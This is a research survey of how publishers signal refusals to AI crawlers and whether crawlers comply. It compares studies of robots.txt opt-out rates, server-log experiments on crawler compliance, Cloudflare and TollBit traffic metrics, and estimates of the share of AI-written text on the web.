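Some signals are ambiguous because they are older than AI chatbots. Publishers have long used the page tags "noarchive" and "nosnippet" to control what search engines show. Microsoft now also treats "noarchive" as a limit on its Copilot assistant, and Google applies "nosnippet" to AI Overviews. IPTC records these tags separately because many publishers who use them may never have had AI in mind.

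In the European Union, the choice of signal can affect whether a publisher has legally reserved its rights. EU copyright law permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible pages unless the rightholder has reserved this use in an appropriate way, such as by "machine-readable means", and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. Lawenda notes that courts disagree on whether a sentence in ordinary language is enough to reserve these rights. A court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt that named only certain AI crawlers insufficient, so a site that most studies count as refusing AI use may not have reserved its rights. The European Commission opened a consultation on the competing protocols in December 2025 but had not published a list of accepted ones by October 2026.

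### The search for a standard vocabulary

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a shared vocabulary for expressing preferences about AI use. The effort grew out of a September 2024 workshop of AI companies, publishers and researchers, held under the Internet Architecture Board, a related body. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) lists several faults that participants found in robots.txt. A site's administrator controls the file, so people who post on a large platform may be unable to state their own preferences. The preferences also don't carry over when someone copies a page to another site. And when one crawler supplies both a search engine and an AI model, a publisher that blocks it to prevent training also loses search traffic.

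The IETF working group first planned to finish in August 2025 and then moved the date to August 2026, according to the history page for the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. At a meeting in Zürich in October 2025, members explored categories based on what an AI system produces, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025). By spring 2026 they had removed the disputed terms on AI output and search from the drafts. The group makes progress at its interim meetings but little between them, according to IETF minutes from that spring.

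The 19 August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two uses. "Train-ai" covers changing the learned parameters of a model that generates content, and "search" covers applications that mainly direct people to the original page. A publisher could write "train-ai=n, search=y" to disallow the first use and allow the second. If a publisher states nothing, its preference is "unknown", and the draft sets no default. If two statements conflict, the stricter one normally applies. According to a notice at the top, the contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" of the group, which posted a further IETF draft in September.

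Neither label in Keller and Thomson's IETF draft covers AI-written summaries, because the draft excludes them from search. A publisher that welcomes search but objects to AI Overviews could not express that with the draft's labels, but it can with Content-Signal, a format Cloudflare introduced in 2025 that has a separate value for AI answers. The two formats also write a refusal of AI training differently. The draft uses "train-ai=n" and Content-Signal uses "ai-train=no". If the IETF finishes its standard, trackers will have to read both formats for years, or their series will show a drop in refusals when publishers have only switched formats.

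### Consent in Crisis

Longpre and colleagues ran the first large study of how permission changes over time, covering about 14,000 domains. They started from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open training datasets that other teams had filtered from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens to each dataset, which gave a combined "head" sample of 3,950 domains because the three lists overlap. They also drew 10,000 domains at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three datasets. For each domain, they collected monthly Wayback Machine copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

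They weighted their results by token share, so a newspaper with millions of words counts for far more than a plumber's home page. For a whole dataset, the restricted share is roughly

$$R = h\,r_{\text{head}} + (1-h)\,r_{\text{rest}},$$

where $h$ is the head's share of all tokens, and $r_{\text{head}}$ and $r_{\text{rest}}$ are the restricted shares within the head and the remainder. The random sample provides the estimate for the remainder. With invented numbers, if the head holds 10% of the tokens and restricts 25% of them, and the remainder restricts 3%, the total is 2.5% + 2.7% = 5.2%. A large change at the biggest sites can therefore coexist with a small change in the dataset as a whole.

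Longpre and colleagues found that the share of tokens from domains that fully refused at least one of the AI organisations in the study rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. In the head, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among the head's news sites it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise began soon after OpenAI and Google published names that site owners could use to refuse those companies.

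These numbers count domains that refused at least one developer, so they are larger than the loss to any single developer. In the head of C4, domains that refused OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. All three datasets came from Common Crawl, so anyone who rebuilt C4 in the same way in 2024 would have lost about 13.3% of the head's tokens, roughly half the OpenAI figure.

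The measured levels are less certain than the upward trend. The San Diego team estimated that the software used in an earlier audit, apparently this one, misread about 10% of robots.txt files. The team told the developers, who have since corrected it. Longpre and colleagues left out domains with no copies in the Wayback Machine, and gaps in the archive make some of their curves jump. They also projected the rise into the future, and later counts have tested that forecast.

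### When terms and robots.txt disagree

Longpre and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to classify each site's terms of service. In April 2024, between 45% and 55% of tokens came from domains whose terms restricted crawling or AI use. Cui and colleagues searched the English-language policies of 122,536 popular sites for phrases such as "train an AI", read the matches and found only 98 sites that banned AI training. The results differ partly because Longpre and colleagues weighted sites by tokens, and partly because they also counted general bans on crawling, which many sites adopted long before chatbots. They found that terms mentioning generative AI became widespread only in 2024. Cui and colleagues' phrase search also misses bans that are worded differently.

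A site's terms and its robots.txt file can conflict. In the head of C4, Longpre and colleagues report anti-crawling terms without a robots.txt file in 35.1% of cases, and a restrictive robots.txt without terms in 20.3%. These can't be shares of all tokens, because the same study found that nearly all of these domains had both documents by 2024. They are probably shares within one category, so they show that mismatches exist but are weak evidence of how common they are overall.

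The smaller comparison by Cui and colleagues is easier to interpret. Of the 98 sites whose terms banned AI training, 43 fully refused GPTBot in robots.txt, 18 let in all 13 training crawlers checked, and none refused all 13. The design magazine *Dwell*, for example, banned AI training in its terms but admitted every crawler in its robots.txt. Cui and colleagues also found 1,583 domains with opposite rules for OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, including the academic publisher Elsevier, which refused GPTBot but gave CCBot full access. Counts of robots.txt refusals therefore miss some owners who object to AI training and include others whose pages AI companies can still get from Common Crawl.

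### Counts since 2024

In the San Diego team's panel of 40,455 popular sites, refusals of AI crawlers rose sharply in autumn 2023. Afterwards, 12% to 14% of the largest sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% to 10% of the others. The share among the largest sites then levelled off and fell slightly towards October 2024. In the 14 months after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 484 sites removed their restrictions on the crawler. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. These publishers had sold access, so it would be a mistake to read their removals as growing comfort with AI.

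*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) used Internet Archive copies of news sites to track which ones refused AI crawlers. Among sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable, the share refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. The share stayed below 10% among sites the service rates as spreading misinformation.

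The most recent broad survey of popular sites is *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services. Of the 11,100 landing pages it covers, 12.7% refuse AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% refuse all bots. Only 1.8% explicitly allow AI crawlers.

| Source | Date | Sites | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Domains in three training datasets, by tokens | Whole site closed to at least one AI organisation | 5–7% of all tokens, 20–33% in the head |
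| Cui and colleagues | April 2024 | 582,281 popular domains with a robots.txt | File names at least one of 18 crawlers | 7.4% |
| *Somesite I Used To Crawl* | October 2024 | 40,455 popular sites with a robots.txt | Whole site closed by name to at least one of 24 crawlers | 12–14% of the largest, 8–10% of the others |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 2025 | 3,179 reliable news sites with a robots.txt | Whole site closed to at least one of 63 crawlers | 60.0% |
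| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million sites in Chrome | Whole site closed to GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Zyte | 2026 | 11,100 landing pages | AI crawler named in a "Disallow" rule | 12.7% |
| IPTC | 2026 | 504 publishers | Whole site closed to CCBot | 41.3% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | Any of several signals against AI training | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) |

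### Why the counts differ

Most of the spread in opt-out rates comes from the choice of sites. Lawenda's study is the clearest test of this, because he used the same method in the same month for every site. He found that 0.70% of all the German sites on his list opted out, compared with 31.3% of the 131 that rank among the world's 10,000 most popular sites. The most popular sites are a very small part of the web, but they supply much of its professional writing and much of the text in training datasets. Rates also vary by kind of site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4% of shopping sites refused GPTBot, compared with 34.2% of news outlets.

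Studies also use different denominators. Cui and colleagues found a robots.txt file on 95% of the domains that responded, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found one on 55.6% of the top million sites, so a share of sites with a file is not comparable with a share of all sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues accept a file only if the server returns plain text, since many servers answer a request for a missing file with an ordinary web page.

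IPTC keeps publishers that refused its own crawler in its denominator, as long as it could reach their site. Leaving them out would make the share of publishers refusing AI crawlers too low, because these publishers are the most likely to refuse. IPTC mistakenly says that leaving them out would bias every percentage upward.

Results also depend on which crawlers a study includes and what it counts as a refusal. In the IPTC tracker, 41.3% of publishers refuse CCBot, but only 1.2% refuse Microsoft's search crawler, Bingbot. About half refuse at least one of the 63 crawlers on its list. Cui and colleagues' figure of 7.4% is the share of files that mention a crawler, whether to refuse or allow it. Their list also includes Bingbot and Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu, which many sites named long before chatbots existed. Only 2.3% of the files mentioned GPTBot.

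Rules against all crawlers are harder to interpret. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4.0% of the top million sites refused even Googlebot. Few site owners would single out Google's search engine, so most of these sites probably block every crawler. If so, only 6 or 7 percentage points of the 10.6% that refused GPTBot reflect a decision about AI.

Zyte reports that 27.2% of sites block all bots, far more than any comparable study found. The San Diego team found a rule blocking all bots on fewer than 2% of popular sites, and counting such rules raises Lawenda's shares by about half a point at most. Zyte may have counted rules that block only part of a site. In the files that Longpre and colleagues collected, 81% of the rules for all crawlers blocked some paths and only 1.3% blocked the whole site. Until Zyte's definition is clear, its headline claim that nearly four in ten sites effectively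 block AI crawlers is unreliable, although its count of sites that block them by name fits the other studies.

### Owners' decisions and platform defaults

Many site owners never write their own robots.txt. The platform that runs their online shop, or the company that hosts their site, writes one for thousands of customers at once. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent" and tried to measure how common it is.

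He compared each site's file with the templates of known companies and sorted the opt-outs into four groups. Vendor defaults are opt-outs that a company applies unless the owner changes them, while vendor options have to be switched on by the owner. Shared files match no template but are identical on at least two sites, which suggests a plugin or a copied list. He classed the rest as individual files.

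Vendor defaults account for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most of the difference comes from the shop platform Shoptet, which offers shop owners separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training, and preselects a refusal of training. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, assuming the shops had no other opt-out signal.

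Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops. On 23 of them, the line first appeared between a copy from mid-August 2026 and one from the first half of September. A monthly series would show Czech refusals rising more than fourfold in a few weeks, though the likely cause was one software release. In a longer series, an analyst could easily attribute such a jump to a new law or a change in public opinion.

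About 60% to 95% of a platform's sites carry an opt-out that the platform sets by default, but at most 2.1% carry one that owners must switch on, such as the robots.txt file that Cloudflare offers to manage for its customers. Most owners appear to leave the setting as they find it, so the setting is weak evidence of what they want. Some owners who keep a default refusal may agree with it, but Lawenda didn't survey them.

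Platforms also account for most of the gap between countries in opt-out rates. In a statistical model that leaves out the sites of one German hosting company, Lawenda found that Czech sites were 3.24 percentage points more likely to opt out than German ones. When he added each site's platform to the model, the gap shrank to 0.33 points. He identifies the platform from the same file that carries the opt-out, so the result is an association and probably overstates the platforms' effect. Still, the smaller gap is a strong reason not to read a ranking of countries by opt-out rate as a ranking of attitudes to AI.

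His random sample from the Slovak registry is the best evidence of how many refusals come from owners. Of its 335 opt-outs, 101 were vendor defaults, 47 were vendor options, 31 were shared files and 156 were individual files. Individual files made up 47% of the sample's opt-outs, compared with 22% on the Common Crawl list. That list misses many deliberate refusals. It omitted 46 of the 47 sites that had switched on Cloudflare's file, because the file blocks Common Crawl's crawler.

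Owners probably wrote fewer than 47% of the opt-outs themselves. In a check of Lawenda's classification, 43% of individual files looked machine-generated. If the same proportion held in the registry sample, owners would have written only about a quarter of the opt-outs. But an owner who switches on a setting or installs a plugin to keep AI crawlers out has also made a decision. The share of deliberate refusals in Slovakia therefore probably lies between a quarter and 70%, the share that remains when vendor defaults are excluded.

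The lack of a refusal is also weak evidence of what an owner wants. The San Diego team surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt, although over 97% wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites. The team also examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Most of those services don't let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace lets customers refuse AI crawlers with a switch, which 17% of the artists on Squarespace had turned on. Lawenda found that 0.19% of Squarespace sites in general had done so. Artists have an unusually strong reason to look for the switch, but the contrast suggests that lack of awareness limits refusals as much as indifference does.

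Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether it should block AI crawlers in its network. Such blocks don't appear in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for them by requesting pages under the names of AI crawlers. Of the reliable news sites, 16.9% refused requests made under the names of Anthropic's crawlers, and fewer than half of those sites had a matching rule in robots.txt. As more owners block crawlers directly, the number of sites that refuse them in robots.txt could level off or fall while the number closed to them keeps rising.

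## Do AI crawlers obey the signals, and who can see it?

Anyone can read a robots.txt file, but the evidence of whether crawlers obey it is in server logs. For each request, a server can record the time, the page, the server's response, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gave. The site's owner can read the logs, and so can companies that host the site or carry its traffic. As Fortune (2026) reports, no single provider sees activity across the whole web, so every published figure describes the sites of one institution or the customers of one company.

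### How a log study works

Researchers first sort the requests by the crawler name each one declares. Names can be false, so they also check whether the request came from a network that the crawler's owner normally uses. Then they change the robots.txt rules and compare each crawler's requests before and after. They need the earlier period because a crawler that would not have requested the forbidden pages anyway would appear to comply even if it had not read the file.

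Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran the first large experiment of this kind, at Duke University. They collected 40 days of logs from 36 university websites, covering about 3.9 million requests and 130 bots that declared a known name. On one busy site, they replaced the robots.txt file every two weeks. The original file disallowed only three minor paths. The second set a 30-second delay between pages, the third allowed only one folder, and the last disallowed the whole site. The two strictest files exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Bingbot, at the university's request.

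For the waiting rule, compliance is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two rules, it is the share of requests that went to permitted pages or to robots.txt itself.

| Bot | Company | 30-second wait | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |
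| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Average of all bots | | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues' conclusion that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules holds on average, but GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot all obeyed the complete ban. The waiting rule's compliance score was high partly because many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before the rule was introduced. ClaudeBot's timing, for example, did not change significantly.

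The 26% average is probably too low. Search engine crawlers scored only 19% under the full ban, although four of the five listed individually scored above 90%. This is most likely because the group average includes exempt crawlers such as Googlebot, whose visits broke no rule. The researchers also dropped any bot that made fewer than five requests under any version of the file, so a bot that read the ban once and left would not count as obedient. And because each version was in place for a different two-week period, a change in a bot's workload could look like a response to the rules.

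Some bots may not have detected that the rules had changed. Of 47 bots, 15 never fetched robots.txt while the full ban was in place. Among AI assistants and AI search crawlers that had fetched a robots.txt file, fewer than 40% consistently fetched it again within a week. A two-week test can therefore make a bot that rarely checks robots.txt look like one that ignores it, though the owner's pages are crawled either way.

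Impostors, which send requests under another bot's name, also complicate the results. Kim and colleagues flagged 18 bots that had a few requests from networks they rarely used. Such requests were few (33 of the 9,103 in Googlebot's name, for example), but the university's own defences had probably already turned away many impostors. An earlier and much smaller test by the San Diego team gave a more favourable result. Of the seven AI crawlers that visited its site, the six whose owners had promised to respect robots.txt did so, and the seventh, Bytespider, did not.

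### Crawlers that collect and fetchers that answer

Training crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot copy pages in bulk to build models later. Search crawlers such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot build the index from which a chatbot picks its sources. User-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User load a page when somebody's question calls for it. Traffic patterns support the distinction. Cloudflare found that requests from ChatGPT-User rose and fell with the time of day in July 2025, as human activity does, while training traffic was erratic.

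Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these fetchers:

| Company | Fetcher | Stated policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | robots.txt rules may not apply, because a user started the request |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores robots.txt, for the same reason |
| Google | Google-Agent | Fetchers of this kind generally ignore robots.txt |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Respects robots.txt, as do the company's other two bots |

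The argument for exempting fetchers from robots.txt is that they stand in for a person's browser, and browsers have never consulted the file. The argument against is that the person may read the page's content in a chatbot's answer and never visit the site. This disputed traffic is a growing share of the traffic to publishers. According to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, the company TollBit saw training crawls fall by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while traffic from fetchers that look up pages for answers rose by around 33%.

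OpenAI used to tell site owners that they could use robots.txt to refuse ChatGPT-User. PPC Land (2026) dates the removal of that promise to 9 December 2025, so ignoring robots.txt broke it only before then. In March 2025, before the change, Cui and colleagues set up a web server, used robots.txt to close one folder to ChatGPT-User, and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that folder. Their log shows ChatGPT-User fetching robots.txt and then the forbidden page within the same second.

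This result seems to contradict the Duke experiment, in which ChatGPT-User obeyed a full ban. But ChatGPT-User largely ignored the Duke rule that left one folder open, and its behaviour under that rule did not differ significantly from the baseline. Both results would make sense if it respected only site-wide bans, though that is only a guess, since Cui and colleagues report a single visit.

### TollBit's counts

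TollBit publishes the best-known regular figures on AI crawlers disobeying robots.txt, based on logs from publishers that use its services. It sells those publishers tools to detect AI bots and charge the bots for access, so it benefits when publishers believe that robots.txt doesn't work. Its figures are still useful, because few other organisations see the logs of thousands of publishers.

The latest edition of TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. It draws on 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that, on the European sites, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot (from the AI search company You.com)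 each did so on nearly half of the European sites that disallowed them by name.

TollBit counts every request to an address disallowed by robots.txt as a bypass, whatever the bot's owner has promised. The count therefore mixes broken promises with visits by fetchers whose owners openly say that robots.txt may not apply to them. The difference matters a great deal for judging whether AI companies keep their word, though it hardly matters to a publisher that wants to keep its pages out of chatbot answers.

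In an earlier edition, *State of the Bots* (2025), TollBit reported that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Part of such a rise can come from publishers closing more pages, even if bots behave the same. For example, if a bot ignores robots.txt and spreads its requests evenly over a set of pages, its bypass rate rises from 10% to 30% when publishers go from closing 10% of the pages to closing 30%. The 15% for 2026 isn't comparable with these figures, because it covers only page fetchers and only European sites.

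A similar problem affects comparisons between bots. PPC Land points out that a bot can't violate a rule that nobody has written, so a newer fetcher's violation count may be low because the fetcher is little known. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

TollBit's regional results also depend heavily on which publishers use it. In the second quarter of 2025, it found that European sites received 27% fewer AI requests than US ones. A year later, it found four times as many AI scrapes on the median European site as on the median North American one. Some of the reversal may be real, but TollBit's mix of publishers has changed, and the earlier comparison probably used averages, not medians. Digiday reports that neither Cloudflare nor the bot-blocking company DataDome sees the same gap in its own data.

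### What Cloudflare Radar publishes

Cloudflare carries traffic for more than 20% of the web, and it too sells tools for blocking and charging AI crawlers. Its free statistics site, Radar, has a page called *AI Insights* that charts requests by bot, the purpose of the crawling, how servers responded, and the ratio of crawling to referrals.

Radar's figures for bots are shares of a total, so one bot's share can fall because others grew. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), based on Radar data, puts Googlebot at 23.8% of AI crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026, down from 41.9% a year earlier. Meta's crawler had 13.1% in September and ClaudeBot 12.0%, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026). Which requests are counted matters even more for the combined share of all bots. Cloudflare's figure of 57.5% for June 2026 covers only requests for web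 pages. Bots made 35.5% of requests of every kind in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). A person's browser also requests the images and scripts on a page, which probably explains most of the difference.

Cloudflare can't observe a crawler's purpose. Its *Glossary* assigns each crawler one category, based on the purpose its company declares. In Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), training made up 79% of AI crawling in July 2025. A year later, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put training at 52% of crawler requests, up from 22% in spring 2025. The two series appear to use different totals. The later one has a separate category for mixed-use crawlers, such as Googlebot, which accounts for over 36% of requests. Google uses Googlebot for both search and AI features, so Cloudflare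 can't tell which purpose a given visit serves.

### Working through the crawl-to-referral ratio

Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, define Cloudflare's ratio as

$$R = \frac{\text{HTML pages requested by a company's crawlers}}{\text{HTML pages requested by visitors whose browser names the company as referrer}}.$$

When somebody clicks a link, the browser usually sends the address of the page containing that link, in a field called the referrer. In July 2025, Anthropic's crawlers requested 38,066 pages for each page view whose referrer was a Claude web address, down from 286,930 in January. Cloudflare links the fall to the search feature that Anthropic added to Claude in March, which put links to sources in its answers.

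Claude's native app sends no referrer, and Belson and Rhea believe that the same is true of other companies' apps, so they say the ratios may be too high by an unknown amount. If a share $s$ of the visits carries a referrer, the corrected ratio is $sR$, where $R$ is the published ratio. If only a quarter did, to invent a figure, the ratio for July would fall from 38,066 to about 9,500. If nine tenths of the crawling was also for training, which has no mechanism for sending visitors back, the ratio for the remaining crawling would be about 950. That is still lopsided, but it is about one fortieth of the published number.

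A change in how links pass referrers can also move the ratio, even when crawling stays the same. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) attributes Anthropic's drop below OpenAI, to 484, partly to ChatGPT's links no longer passing a referrer. A publisher that took the new ranking as a sign that Anthropic was sending more visitors per page crawled would be partly misreading a change in OpenAI's software.

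Other distortions make the ratio too low. The numerator leaves out crawlers that don't declare themselves and pages that a company gets through Common Crawl or another supplier. A company can also use one copy of a page for many answers. TollBit built test pages with a code that changed every second, and found that ChatGPT kept returning the same code for about 30 minutes and Claude for more than 16 days. But the definition seems to count any HTML response, so the ratio may be inflated by the error pages that blocked crawlers receive.

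Products with similar names measure different things. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare's dashboard for individual customers counts referrals using tags in the links instead of the referrer field, and that Microsoft's Clarity analytics service has its own version of the measure. TollBit reported 179 AI bot visits per referral for European publishers in the first half of 2026, but this figure can't be compared with any of Cloudflare's.

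### Blocking at the network

A network operator can refuse a crawler's requests before they reach the site, so the crawler's owner no longer decides whether to comply. According to Weiss and colleagues, Cloudflare has offered owners of new domains a setting since July 2025 that blocks AI training crawlers unless the owner changes it. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* set out separate controls for training, search and "agent" traffic, with ChatGPT-User classed as an agent. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 new domains would by default block training and agent traffic on pages with ads but still allow search crawlers.

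Crawlers with several purposes fall under the strictest rule that applies. Cloudflare said it would therefore block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot for customers who choose to block training, unless they opt out. These customers could then lose search visitors.

Blocking is already visible in Radar's data. SEOmator found that 38.1% of crawler requests received a "4xx" error in September 2026, up from 33.1% in January. These errors include missing pages, but the code for a deliberate refusal alone made up 23.8% of requests. As blocking spreads, logs will contain fewer successful visits to forbidden pages, which researchers could easily mistake for better behaviour by the crawlers.

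Blocks work only against traffic that the operator can recognise. Cloudflare's list of verified bots relies on published network addresses, and in 2025 the company said Anthropic lagged in publishing its addresses, which made its crawler easier to impersonate. Cloudflare has also accused Perplexity of running an undeclared crawler alongside its declared one. TollBit says agents in some AI browsers look the same as human visitors in a site's logs, so its counts of AI visits leave them out.

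### What an outsider can check

Anyone with a website can repeat the test by Cui and colleagues, which needed only a server, a folder closed to crawlers and a question to a chatbot. Such a test can prove that a fetcher visited a forbidden page on a given day, but not that a company always obeys, because its crawlers may behave differently elsewhere or use another name.

Researchers without access to the logs can test whether a chatbot returns live information from a site, but this is weaker evidence. Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five sites that refused its fetcher, and between 36% and 60% of the answers were correct. This suggests that ChatGPT accessed the sites, but the same facts may have appeared on other sites or in a search engine's index.

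Outsiders can see almost nothing of what happens to a page after a crawler copies it. Cui and colleagues looked for evidence by asking models to produce the next sentence of articles from sites that refuse AI crawlers, and found several hundred close matches. But the prompts for the commercial models included words from the sentence the model was supposed to remember. Most of the articles also dated from before 10 May 2023, months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so a model could have learned them before their publishers had any rule against that crawler. The researchers add that the text could also have come from licensing deals or data vendors. Only the developers' records of what they collected, when and from whom could show whether they trained on pages despite a refusal.

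## How much of the web is written by AI, and why do estimates differ?

Published estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from 10% to 50%, mostly because researchers count different things. Roughly a quarter of pages with more than about 80 words of text contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. About half of new English-language articles were mostly AI-written. Detector errors barely change the figure for articles, but they can badly distort the small shares estimated for 2023 and any share that includes text from the newest models.

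### Five series

Bestvater and colleagues, Dolezal and colleagues, and Visokay and colleagues estimate the share of pages that contain AI text. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole sites and counts those whose prose is mostly machine-written.

| Series | Sample | Denominator | Detector | What counts as AI | Result |
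|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 pages from 49 Common Crawl snapshots, 2021–2026 | English-language pages | Open Pangram | A score of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 | 10% of all pages in July 2026, 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Pages first archived in each of 33 months, August 2022 to May 2025 | English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words | Pangram v3, on the longest paragraph | AI-generated or AI-assisted text | 35.3% by May 2025, of which 17.6 points fully generated |
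| Graphite | 55,400 articles dated January 2020 to March 2026 | English articles of at least 100 words | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | Most of the article is AI text | 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, 2019–2026 | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on pages with English | AI-generated or AI-edited text, after correction for errors | 23.6% in August 2026, 32.8% of English-only pages |
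| He, Ardi and colleagues | 117,069 sites in Common Crawl, 15 pages each | English sites with at least 15 pages of prose | Binoculars | Most of the site's prose is AI text | 20.9% of sites first archived in January–July 2026 |

The company Pangram trains its detectors on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Open Pangram is a smaller version that anyone can download. Binoculars is a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how unlikely a text is according to one language model and divides this by how unlikely that model's own predictions are according to a second one. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text, because language models tend to choose words that other language models rate as likely.

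Four of the five teams used a Pangram detector, and the company gave three of them credits or access. When these series agree, it is partly because they rely on the same company's software. Neither the shared software nor the company's support shows that the results are wrong, and Dolezal and colleagues chose the detector before they applied for a grant.

### Old pages and new pages

Bestvater and colleagues found AI text in 10% of the stock of pages and in 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Let $x$ be the share of all sampled pages that people published after ChatGPT's release. If undated pages resemble dated ones, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of older pages, then

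$$10 = 35x + 1\,(1-x), \qquad x = \frac{9}{34} \approx 0.26.$$

The two figures are therefore consistent if about a quarter of the sampled pages postdate ChatGPT.

The calculation assumes that undated pages, which are most of the sample, resemble dated ones, and this is its weak point. Chatbots may have written a smaller share of undated contact pages and price lists than of dated blog posts. If the AI share among all recent pages were 20% instead of 35%, $x$ would be 9/19, or 47%. The calculation shows that the numbers can be consistent, but it is a poor way to measure the age of the web.

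Bestvater and colleagues describe their 35% as in line with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found, but the two figures cover different periods. Dolezal and colleagues measured pages that the Internet Archive first captured around May 2025. The pages that Bestvater and colleagues dated span December 2022 to July 2026, including the first months, when AI had written very little. If the share has been rising, the average over that period is lower than the share in the latest month.

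Graphite's series is a better match. Its share of new articles that are mostly AI-written was 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, then stayed near 50%. If people published at a steady pace and the share rose in a straight line between those points, the average for all articles from the release to July 2026 would be about 39%, close to the 35% for dated pages. Since dated pages are often articles, two of the most widely quoted results, 10% and 50%, could easily describe the same web.

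### Which pages count

The estimates that differ most come from two studies that used the same archive and the same detector. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimated that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text. A month earlier, Bestvater and colleagues had found 10%.

Much of the gap comes from pages with little text. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, which are about 42% of all captures. If none of those pages contained AI text, including them would cut the estimate from 32.8% to about 19%. They also ran the detector only on each page's main text, whereas Bestvater and colleagues used all the text on the page, which can include menus and footers. Visokay and colleagues then raised their estimate to allow for AI text that the detector misses.

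Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of all English-language captures if they had not extracted the main text. They write that this range brackets the 10% found by Bestvater and colleagues, but 10% is below the range, so part of the gap remains. Different detector cut-offs are a likely cause, since a looser cut-off flags more AI text and more human text. Bestvater and colleagues chose theirs so that Open Pangram's results would match those of a commercial Pangram model, and it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The cut-off Visokay and colleagues used flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022.

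Other choices about which pages to include also raise the estimate. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words, but on 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150. Their model doesn't fully adjust for the detectors' weakness on short text, so the real difference may be smaller. The share was 17.0% among pages with no English. By domain, it was 29.5% on .com, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. A study of long English pages on commercial sites would therefore find a much higher share of AI text than a study of the whole web.

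Bestvater and colleagues found a similar ranking, but their sample was too small to support strong conclusions about government sites. Their figure of 0.76% for .gov in the first half of 2026 is based on about five flagged pages out of 669.

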